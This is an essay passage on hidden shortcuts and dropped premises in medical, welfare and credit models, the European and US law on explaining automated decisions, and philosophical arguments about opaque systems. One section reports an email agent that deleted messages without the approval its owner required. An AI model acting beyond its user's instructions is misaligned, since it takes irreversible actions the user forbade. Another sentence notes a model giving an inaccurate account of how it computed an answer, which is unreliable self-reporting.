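Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on another of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients. The model adds up a separate risk score for each input and for a few pairs of inputs, and displays each score as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 for logistic regression. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project hadn't recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier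 or more aggressive care.

An expert can set the asthma score to zero or redraw the graph by hand. A score of zero would drop asthma from the model, which would still underestimate the danger to asthmatics who stay at home. The right score has to come from medical knowledge, because the records presumably contain few asthmatics who stayed at home.

### Which hospital took the X-ray

A model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays is supposed to use signs of disease in the lungs. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed that such a model can also use signs of which hospital took the image. Their 158,323 X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only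 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

In the combined NIH and Mount Sinai collections, about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without it. A rule that ignored the lungs and simply ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily learn this rule, since one that Zech and colleagues trained to identify an image's source was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each collection.

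Their pneumonia model, trained on both collections, had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Within a single source, where knowing the hospital doesn't help to rank patients, the AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the two sources apart. The model must also have used something else in the images, which may have been signs of disease or signs of the department, since networks could recognise that too.

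To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on the familiar sources. When the rates differed about tenfold, its performance improved on the familiar sources but not in Indiana.

These were research models, so no patient's care depended on them. Finding the shortcut required images and diagnoses from several hospitals, which a hospital that buys such a model may not have.

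DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found a similar fault in models that appeared to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They used explanation tools to show that the models relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and they blame the way researchers had collected the training data. For example, if all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another, a model can use any difference between the sources to predict the label. They also warn that testing on outside data isn't enough to rule out a shortcut. The outside data may contain the same one.

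*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports tests of four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for shortcuts. In COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, differences in sharpness and contrast helped to separate positive from negative images. The tests found no such shortcuts in the other three collections, which medical professionals had curated.

### Cost in place of need

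Many US health systems give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to help choose the patients. The software is meant to select patients by how much care they need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that instead predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

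The algorithm used predicted healthcare costs to select patients for extra care. Sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, in part because they had less access to care. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing this gap would raise the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

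Training had not removed a premise in this case. The software didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, actual costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An auditor who tested how well it predicted cost, its training target, would have found little wrong, and a perfect trace of its calculations would have shown a sensible forecast of cost.

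The researchers found the problem by comparing the software's scores with patients' health. They worked with a large hospital and had the software's inputs, scores and target, as well as medical records for nearly 50,000 patients. The software's manufacturer, which had no part in the study, later repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. In that group, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the target to a combination of health and cost, kept the rest of the training process the same, and found that the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

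Human review had a much smaller effect. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but 19.2% of the patients who joined were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if enrolment had depended on the score alone.

### Welfare investigations in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to help decide which of its 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, command of Dutch, the length of their last relationship and caseworkers' impressions of them, instead of the relevant premise, which would be something the person had done, such as failing to report income. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, 2023) and a technical companion, *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues), explain how the model worked.

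Some of the faults were design decisions. The target did not distinguish honest mistakes on forms from deliberate fraud. The city also removed a premise before training began by replacing the content of caseworkers' comments with a 1 if there was any comment and a 0 if there was none. A note that someone "shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note that he showed no such desire.

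Another fault was that the model learned in training to give young people higher scores, with little evidence for doing so. The data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, but only 52 were under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880. Age nevertheless became by far the most important input.

The reporters used a large removal test to measure the effects of individual inputs. They made two copies of the training data, listing everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and ran the model on both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. By the same method, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be in that group as people with good Dutch. Some of the altered files described unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a young child, but tests on artificial data mostly gave similar results.

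The reporters spent nearly two years getting the model and its training data. They contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam gave them the model. The city refused to release the training data, but accidentally included it in a file of charts it sent instead. Feathers (2023) summed up the difficulty in the title of a newsletter, *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*. The people under investigation knew far less than the reporters. An external audit backed by the Dutch government, described by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, found that citizens couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them.

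The city suspended the model in 2021 after that audit, before the reporters published. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, date its end to 2023 and link it to the reporting. They also argue that examining the model's categories could have revealed its biases before the city used it. A list of inputs would have been enough to raise concern about language skills, though it wouldn't have shown how much they affected the model's output.

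### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam's model was supposed to identify welfare applications that needed further investigation. It had only 15 inputs, none of which stated gender or ethnic background, and it was similar in type to the readable model that Caruana and colleagues had used. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what happened when the city tested it.

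In a trial that had no consequences for applicants, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. The city responded by changing how much each past application counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. In tests, much of the bias disappeared.

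The city then used the retrained model on all new applications for three months in 2023. This time, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, but the share that found a problem barely changed. The city abandoned the model that November.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging people was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversed bias. Nobody has explained the reversal, so the case isn't clear evidence of a lost premise. It does show the limits of a readable model, because the city could inspect every input and its effect on the score but learned about the reversal only from the results of real decisions.

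Amsterdam was unusually open and released its code and documents as soon as Lighthouse Reports asked. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. The reporters had to trust those totals, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### An instruction that disappeared

A premise can also be an instruction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks). She told it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. Goldman (2026) reports that it started deleting emails without asking, and that Yue had to run to her computer to stop it.

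Agents like OpenClaw condense their earlier messages when a task produces too much text, which is called compaction. Yue's agent had worked well on a small test inbox. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she explains that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which made the agent lose her instruction.

The published accounts all rely on Yue's posts, but they differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman writes that it deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails. Yue also wrote that she hadn't worked out whether another instruction had contributed. Her account is decent evidence that the agent acted without the approval she had required, but weaker evidence that compaction was the only cause.

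### What it took to find them

| Case | What exposed the problem | What the investigators needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma | Reading a learned rule | A readable model and doctors to explain the rule |
| Chest X-rays | Comparing results within and between hospitals | Images and diagnoses from several hospitals |
| Care management | Comparing scores with health | Scores and medical records for thousands of patients |
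| Rotterdam | Changing one input at a time | The model and realistic files to run through it |
| Amsterdam | Counting wrong flags in each group | The results of investigations, by group |
| Email agent | Watching it delete emails | The owner's own screen |

Yue was the only affected person who could have found the problem on her own, because she knew what she had told the agent and could see it doing something else. A welfare recipient in Rotterdam might know only that an investigator had come to her door.

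Explaining decisions to the individuals affected would have been of limited help, because most of these problems are visible only across many people. If the care-management software passed over a Black patient and the hospital gave her a complete and correct explanation of her score, she would see an accurate forecast of her costs. She would need other patients' records to discover that equally sick White patients had higher scores.

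An auditor needs both the model and the outcomes to learn which inputs affect the scores and whether the model is wrong more often about some groups. The Rotterdam reporters had the model but not the results of individual investigations, so they could show that being a woman raised a person's score, but not whether the city wrongly suspected women more often than men. In Amsterdam, the totals showed how often the model was wrong about each group, but not which inputs were responsible.

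Affected people can still help investigators decide what to look for. The reporters in Rotterdam interviewed more than a dozen people who had been through fraud investigations and used what they learned to choose which combinations of characteristics to test.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

These cases can't show how common lost premises are, because nobody knows how many similar cases remain undetected. If there are N systems in use, a share p of them have lost a premise, and investigators detect a share d of those, then

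known cases = N × p × d

Six known cases among 10,000 systems could mean that only six were faulty and investigators found them all, or equally that 6,000 were faulty and they found one in a thousand.

Detection also depends on who agrees to be examined. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED chose Rotterdam because it was the only city that would share its code, not because its system was especially novel. Amsterdam cooperated readily, apparently because it had worked hard to make its model fair. Cities that refused might have worse models or just be more secretive.

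A strange pattern is easier to catch than a plausible one. It is obviously odd for asthma to protect people from pneumonia. The patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease came from the same project's data, but about twenty years passed before Caruana and colleagues pointed them out.

A few of the studies report results for a fixed set of tests. Zech and colleagues found that performance was significantly worse on outside data in three of five comparisons, and the tests for sharpness and contrast detected shortcuts in one of four X-ray collections. But the researchers chose these sets by hand, and the sets are far too small to represent medical imaging, let alone lending or welfare.

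To estimate how common these cases are, researchers would have to draw a random sample of systems from a reasonably complete list and test the whole sample, including systems that nobody suspects. The EU's AI Act will require developers to register high-risk systems, and that register could supply part of the list. The researchers would still need each system's outcomes, and most of the cities that the Rotterdam reporters approached wouldn't even share their code.

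## What the law requires people to be told

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. She had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria although, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out, her credit score was good. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't provided this information, but the court that had to enforce the ruling didn't know what the company should hand over, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

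### The procedure and principles actually applied

The CJEU replied on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used, and how.

The company can't comply by handing over its algorithm or listing every step of the computation. Neither is concise and intelligible enough, according to Mondaq's summary of the case. With a neural network, either would produce something like the lender's printout of parameters, which would be complete and accurate, but CK couldn't use it to find out why she had failed. A general account of how credit checks work isn't enough either, because it would be the same for every customer. In the CJEU's view, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result.

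The two-weight loan model from earlier is a good test of that suggestion. It multiplies income (1 if sufficient, 0 if not) by 0.1 and the postcode code (3 in the favoured district, 0 in the other) by 0.3, so living in the favoured district adds 0.9 to the score. The lender approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more. An applicant with sufficient income in the other district scores 0.1. If the lender tells her that a different postcode would have raised her score to 1, she learns that the model uses postcode as a shortcut.

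Her neighbour, whose income is insufficient, scores 0. The lender could tell him that sufficient income would have raised his score only to 0.1, which would reveal that income never changes the decision. But it could also tell him that he would have got the loan with sufficient income and an address in the other district, which is true but hides the fact that the address alone would have been enough. So whether a notice of this kind exposes a dropped premise depends on which changes the lender reports.

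The words "actually applied" should rule out a made-up account, such as when a lender says it subtracts rent from income but its model uses postcode. The applicant can't tell, though, because the false account would be just as convincing as a true one. A court or regulator is better placed to check. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the material to the court or regulator, which then decides how much the person gets to see.

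### SCHUFA and the four Dresden cases

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, says it holds data on about 68 million people, according to the consumer federation vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank or other business relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to deal with someone. A bureau therefore can't avoid the GDPR's duties by arguing that the bank made the final decision.

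Four people went to court over letters that SCHUFA had sent them in 2023. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, by the lawyer Pfitzer (2026), describes one of these letters, sent to a man. It contained a table of every score for him that SCHUFA had sent to its customers in the previous twelve months, with a rating between "++" and "--" for each type of data, such as past payment problems, recent credit activity and length of credit history. His estimated chance of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in enquiries from the same bank, and the letter contained no explanation for the difference.

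The higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose more, including the weight of the criteria that mattered most. SCHUFA appealed, and on 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, set aside the orders against SCHUFA in all four cases and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing. The lead case is I ZR 227/25.

SCHUFA won because the Dresden court had treated the scores' actual effect on people as irrelevant. In the Federal Court's view, the right to an explanation exists only if a business based its decision mainly on the score. In those cases, the bureau must explain the criteria it used to rate each type of data and how it weighed the types against each other. It must also address obvious anomalies, such as very different scores for the same person. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*,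 reports from the written judgments that SCHUFA can't refuse simply by saying that its method is secret. A court or regulator has to weigh the two sides' interests.

An applicant can rarely see how a bank reaches its decision, so the court also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. She has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that the business turned her down at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was the main reason unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that. One objection was that German banks are legally obliged to assess creditworthiness themselves. The judges replied that this duty doesn't show how much weight the score has in practice. That seems right, and it applies to learned rules generally, since an obligation to consider a premise isn't evidence that a person or model took it into account.

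An explanation that met this standard would probably reveal any type of data that had no weight, since SCHUFA would have to say how it weighs the types. A single item that SCHUFA stores but doesn't count could more easily go unnoticed, because it needn't describe every step. The applicant also gets nothing to compare the weights with. According to Pfitzer, the court found no right under the GDPR to information about how scientifically sound the scoring model is.

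SCHUFA may also not have to explain the score that people see, the "base score", which it says it calculates only to inform them. If no business receives this score, nobody can have relied on it, and the right to an explanation doesn't apply.

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but criticises the court for giving people a right to examine the scoring only after it has harmed them. Lost premises can also harm people who are approved. People who get loans they can't afford because a model left out their rent have no refusal to challenge, so under this approach they would find it hard to demand an explanation in time for it to help.

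### Recalculating the score without each item

A lower court, the regional court in Bayreuth, had already ordered a more precise disclosure in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025). A woman had applied to several banks for consumer loans of around €3,000, and all of them refused her. The court ordered the credit bureau to state, for each score it had sent to those banks, what the score would have been without each item of data.

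The court order requires the bureau to run a removal test. The judge also anticipated redundant inputs, such as payslips and bank statements. If removing similar items one at a time doesn't change the score, the bureau has to group them and give the score without the whole group.

Such an order could also test what a company says about its own model. The bureau told the court that it used address, age and sex only to identify the woman, not to calculate her score. If her score changed when the bureau left out her address, that statement would be wrong.

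The order doesn't specify how to calculate a score "without" an item, and the choice can change the answer completely. The refused applicant with sufficient income lives in the wrong district, so her postcode is coded as 0. Suppose half of the lender's old files come from each district. The lender could leave out an item by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average in the old files.

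| How the lender leaves an item out | Full score | Score without income | Score without postcode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sets it to zero | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Uses the average | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

She would learn from the first row that her postcode made no difference, and from the second that she would have got the loan without it. Both calculations are correct, and a lender free to choose would presumably prefer the first.

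Even with a sensible method, "no change" doesn't prove that the model has dropped an item, because the item may have made no difference for this applicant. Redundant items that aren't similar could also be missed, because the order groups only similar ones. Still, of these duties, this one comes closest to a real test for a dropped premise. The order came from a first-instance judgment, and the Federal Court's later standard requires criteria and weights, not recalculated scores.

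### Germany's new rule on scoring

A new section of Germany's data protection act, § 37a, took effect on 20 November 2026. It allows automated scoring on certain conditions. The text appears in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a committee report from April. People can ask for:

- the personal data and criteria that went into the score
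- the weights of the categories and individual criteria that influenced it most
- how informative the particular score is
- the scores themselves and who received them

The list of data would show if a lender never gave its model the rent, but not if the model received the rent and ignored it. In the second case, rent would appear among the data used but not among the strongest criteria, just as it would if it had a small but proper weight.

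The Federal Court has already found two of these phrases, "most strongly" and "informative value", too vague for the orders that the Dresden court had made against SCHUFA, and it told the claimants to be more specific. The new law uses the same German wording for both phrases. Courts will have to decide how many criteria count as the strongest, and lenders have an obvious interest in a short list.

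The section also restricts which premises a score may use. Scores may not use addresses, age, sex, names or data from social networks, so a lender could no longer use postcode as an obvious shortcut. If another input tracks postcode closely, however, a model could use that instead. The section also excludes payments into and out of bank accounts, where a bureau would most easily find someone's wages and rent. The law therefore keeps some relevant facts out of the score, for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

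Any data used in a score must be shown, by a recognised statistical method, to be relevant to the prediction. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds because it would allow a shortcut such as postcode, which predicted the right answer on all of the lender's old files.

Finally, people can contest a decision based on a score, give their own view and have a human decide. That may be the better protection against a dropped premise. A loan officer who reads the tenancy agreement can see that the rent is high, whatever the model did with it, but only if she starts from the documents rather than the score. The Bayreuth court found that the bureau in that case let people correct their data but had no procedure for challenging the calculation.

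### Specific reasons for refusal in the United States

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give a refused applicant the specific reasons for the refusal, or tell her that she can ask for them. It doesn't require them to explain how their system works. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

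Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. If the lender used a scoring system, it can name only factors that the system scored, and it can't omit one that was a principal reason. It must name the actual factor even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness, but it doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

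The commentary also accepts picking the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. In the two-weight model, the refused applicant gets 0.1 for income, where the average is 0.05, and 0 for postcode, where the average is 0.45. The applicant falls short only on postcode, so the notice has to name it. An accurate US notice would therefore expose this shortcut without anyone having to demand an explanation in court.

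A notice listing the reasons for a refusal is much less useful for exposing a dropped premise. Suppose an applicant has a modest income and very low rent. The intended rule would approve her, but the model ignores rent and refuses her. The notice gives her income as the reason and omits rent, because it lists only what counted against her. It would also omit rent if the model had counted it fully in her favour and she had still narrowly missed the threshold, so she can't tell from the notice whether the model ignored her rent.

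The method also assumes that each factor has its own points. A neural network has no separate points for a factor such as rent, so the lender has to estimate each factor's effect on the score with an attribution method, and those methods often disagree about which factors rank highest.

### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds another right. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly affects someone. That person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The systems covered include those that assess creditworthiness or help decide who gets public benefits, so the right could help people in the position of Rotterdam's welfare recipients. It doesn't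 cover most medical devices, which are high-risk under a different part of the Act.

The rules for these high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 has little to apply to before then. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

The main advantage of Article 86 of the AI Act is that it also covers decisions in which a person took part. The GDPR's right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender might avoid it by having an officer sign off each refusal. Under Article 86, an organisation that used the model's output must still give an explanation.

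As worded, the law requires little detail in that explanation. A lender could truthfully say that its model estimated the risk of default, that an officer reviewed the estimate, and that the main elements were the applicant's income and credit history, even if the model had dropped rent. A court might read "main elements" more strictly, perhaps by drawing on the CJEU's judgment in CK's case, but as it stands this looks like the weakest of the duties for finding a lost premise.

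### Weights that are secret and weights that nobody knows

A company that says it can't tell an applicant how much her rent counted may be unwilling to say, or it may not know. Courts have mostly dealt with companies that were unwilling. According to Blasek (2025), SCHUFA's scoring is a black box for legal reasons. The law required a recognised statistical method, such as logistic regression, and in 2014 the Federal Court of Justice protected the formula and its weights as trade secrets.

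Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, as the small loan formula does, and turns the total s into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

If an input rises by one unit and the others stay the same, the odds p ÷ (1 − p) are multiplied by e to the power of that input's weight. A weight of zero means that the model doesn't use the input. A company with a model like this can check one number to see whether the model has dropped rent, and a judge can order the company to disclose that number.

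SCHUFA has since changed its method. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, dates the change to 17 March 2026. The company describes the new score as transparent and based on twelve criteria, while Vzbv's June report deals with complaints about whether people can understand it. The October judgments concern letters from 2023, so the court didn't have to decide whether SCHUFA must explain to a person why the new method changed her score. Its remark that a bureau must deal with obvious discrepancies might be a starting point for claiming such an explanation.

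A judge who had every parameter of a neural network still wouldn't know how much weight it gives to rent, so disclosure doesn't solve the problem. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets rests on the assumption that the company has an explanation and is withholding it. A judge who doubts this could ask how the company would find the weight of one named input. The weight is a secret if someone at the company could look it up, but the company has only an estimate to protect if someone would have to run an attribution tool.

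Read strictly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" might make it unlawful to use such a network for these decisions, because the lender can't describe what it applied. The CJEU didn't go that far. It suggested that a company might describe how different data would have changed the result, which points to a milder reading. A lender can do this by running the file again with different data. The milder reading seems more likely to prevail, and it would let a lender comply without knowing its own model's decision rule.

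### Whether technical explanations are a legal fiction

Some legal scholars doubt that explanation rights achieve much. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that the explanations computer scientists know how to produce may not match what the law means by meaningful information about the logic of a decision. They also warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to an explanation can make people think they have a remedy when most lack the time, money and expertise to use it.

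A harsher version of this critique treats technical explanations as a fiction. Suppose a lender uses LIME to write its refusal notices. Each notice describes LIME's weighted sum, which only approximates the model that made the decision, and the lender may have chosen LIME because it gave the most convenient list of factors. The applicant gets what looks like a statement of reasons and the lender has met its legal duty, but neither knows whether the model used her rent.

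This is a strong objection to notices that rest on approximations, but it doesn't apply to every technical explanation. In the Bayreuth order, the court asked what the score would have been without each item. Once the court defines "without", the answer may not be a reason in the sense that a loan officer has reasons, but it is a fact about the scoring system that anyone with access can check by running it again. Edwards and Veale themselves saw promise in explanations that stay close to the individual case and come from querying a model from outside, partly because these needn't expose a company's secrets. A legislator who took the critique seriously could require results of this kind and reject attribution scores as a substitute.

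That reply does not refute the point about time and money. The Bayreuth claimant had to go through a long list of bank enquiries with the judge and explain what she had applied for each time. She won her explanation and €3,000 in damages, but most of her other claims failed, and the court made her pay three quarters of the costs. The four people in the Dresden cases received their letters in 2023, and more than three years later they are still waiting for a new hearing.

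## Arguments and experiments on justifying decisions whose reasons are unknown

A court can order a lender to explain a refusal, but philosophers disagree about whether the lender owes the applicant an explanation. In the earlier example, the lender refuses an applicant with a modest income and very low rent only because its model has dropped rent, and neither she nor the lender knows this. Some philosophers think the lender needs only good evidence that its model is usually right. Others think it owes her reasons she can use, or at least proper attention to the facts about her. Two further views are that loan officers are just as opaque as models, and that the lender should explain how it made the rule and why the rule is sensible.

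### Whether a good track record is enough

The argument from reliability runs as follows:

1. People can justifiably believe a result if it comes from a process that is usually right.
2. Tests and experience can show that a process is usually right even if nobody knows how it works.
3. So people can justifiably believe the results of an opaque model.

Medicine offers some support for the view that a tested result can be a better guide than a convincing explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials later showed that the theory was false.

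Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of this argument called computational reliabilism. They rely on four kinds of evidence: checks against known answers and experimental data, tests of whether a result is just a quirk of the model, the record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. They also argue that explanation tools can't replace this evidence. If a tool produces a readable account of a model, a doctor still needs a reason to believe the account, and the tool may be as opaque as the model. (This doesn't count against a model that people can read directly, since it needs no separate tool.)

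Their conclusion covers what to believe, not what to do. Suppose a reliable model predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. One doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both can accept the prediction, but someone still has to weigh the risks.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, object that a reliable model can become unreliable without anyone noticing. They imagine a model that estimates how severe a patient's cancer is. A toxic factory makes severe cancer more common in one zip code, so when a scan is unclear, the model correctly favours a severe diagnosis for residents. The factory then closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model still favours a severe diagnosis for them. Some patients have unnecessary surgery, which is hard to detect because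 nobody sees what would have happened without it. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would reveal the problem.

Durán and Jongsma don't discuss this example in *Response to our reviewers* (2021), but they say their list of evidence is open to additions, so they could require regular retesting. That would be a reasonable reply, but a lender would have the same difficulty as the surgeons, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to a random sample of the people its model rejects, which could be expensive.

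A model can also be reliable overall but unreliable for people like the refused applicant. Suppose it is right about 950 of 1,000 applicants but wrong about 30 of the 40 whose rent is unusually low, as hers is. Its accuracy is 95% overall but 25% for that group. A defender of reliability can agree that the lender should have tested this group separately, but the lender would first have to suspect that rent was the problem. And if the model had been right about most people with low rent, the reliability argument would give her no grounds to complain that the model left out a premise.

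In the asthma case, the models correctly predicted who would die after the usual care. On this view, the mistake would have been to use them to decide whom to send home, a use nobody had tested. A defender of reliability would therefore approve a model only for the exact decision on which it had proved reliable, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

Some of these philosophers go further and say that preferring readable but less accurate models in medicine may be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret. This matters even to someone who cares only about patients' health, because an accurate model does no good if doctors won't use it.

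### Reasons that a person can use

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from what people need when an institution has power over them. In outline, her argument is:

1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to put their case to decision-makers and to plan around the rules.
2. Opacity seriously threatens this interest in hierarchical institutions that people can't freely leave.
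3. Protecting the interest requires explanations of which rules led to a decision and what justifies those rules.
4. Institutions can provide these explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to them.

The applicant can't object that the lender overlooked her rent, because she doesn't know that it did. She might also move somewhere even cheaper to improve her chances, which won't help.

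In *No right to an explanation*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. According to MINT Research's 2025 summary of the paper, they accept that explanations can be valuable but think a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The applicant's case partly supports this. She wants a correct decision most of all, and an officer who reviewed her documents from scratch could provide one without learning what the model had done.

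A supporter of Vredenburgh could answer that people rarely ask for a review unless they suspect a mistake. This is a good answer if the explanation is true and specific enough to make an applicant suspect one. A vague or false explanation would leave her no better off, and she usually can't check it herself. The usefulness of a right to an explanation is therefore limited by how well the lender understands its own model, and a lender that uses a large neural network may be unable to provide an adequate explanation. The fourth premise is safest where a readable model is about as accurate as the neural network, which Rudin thinks is often the case.

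In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, David Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that decision-makers owe people due consideration. On their view, the wrong lies in how the lender reaches its decision, not in what it tells the applicant afterwards. A lender has to take account of the relevant facts about an applicant and respond to them properly, and it may fail to do so if it relies on an opaque model.

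This position comes closest to describing what went wrong for the applicant. Her rent was relevant and the lender ignored it. That would still be true if the lender had approved her, or if some other fact had made the refusal correct. She would have a complaint even if she never asked for an explanation.

Deciding which facts deserve consideration is difficult. A lender can fairly ignore how long an applicant has had her phone number, and it could argue that ignoring her rent is also fair if rent doesn't help predict repayment. Grant and colleagues could reply that rent is still relevant if the loan is supposed to be affordable, but a lender that only wants its money back might reject that purpose. Grant and colleagues also treat the duty as a strong reason against opaque systems, not an absolute ban, so a large enough gain in accuracy could presumably outweigh it.

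### The comparison with human deciders

Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether critics of opaque models apply a double standard. Their argument is roughly this:

1. We accept decisions from judges, doctors and officials who give ordinary reasons, without asking how their brains produced the decision.
2. Those reasons are often a poor guide to what caused the decision.
3. We should hold people and machines to the same standard unless some relevant difference separates them.
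4. So we shouldn't require a machine to reveal its inner workings when we would accept ordinary reasons from a person.

The best-known evidence for the second premise comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. 40% chose the pair on the far right, and only 12% chose the one on the far left. None of the shoppers mentioned position, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out a plausible cause for their behaviour instead of observing the real one. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 in an addition that it had done another way.

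The stockings experiment leaves open the possibility that people's stated reasons sometimes affect what they do. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair, so something irrelevant had to determine their choice. A loan officer, by contrast, can reread the tenancy agreement if the applicant asks whether she looked at the rent, and she can change her mind even if her first explanation for the refusal was wrong. The model will still ignore the rent however many times someone resubmits the file.

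Scale is another relevant difference, as Hatherley points out when discussing updates. Ten officers who each overlook something will usually overlook different things, so an applicant might do better with another officer or another bank. But if every branch uses the same model, everyone with low rent gets the same wrong answer.

A model is also much easier to test than an officer. An auditor can submit the same file twice with a different rent, but an officer who has seen the first file will probably recognise the second. So it may be fair to demand more of a model simply because it is easier to test. Zerilli and colleagues could accept this, because it is an argument for testing models rather than for explaining every detail of how they work.

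If bank officers and models are held to the same standard, an applicant can't complain merely because a model's reasons are hidden. But a bank would normally have to correct an officer who overlooked her rent, so it should also correct a model that does the same.

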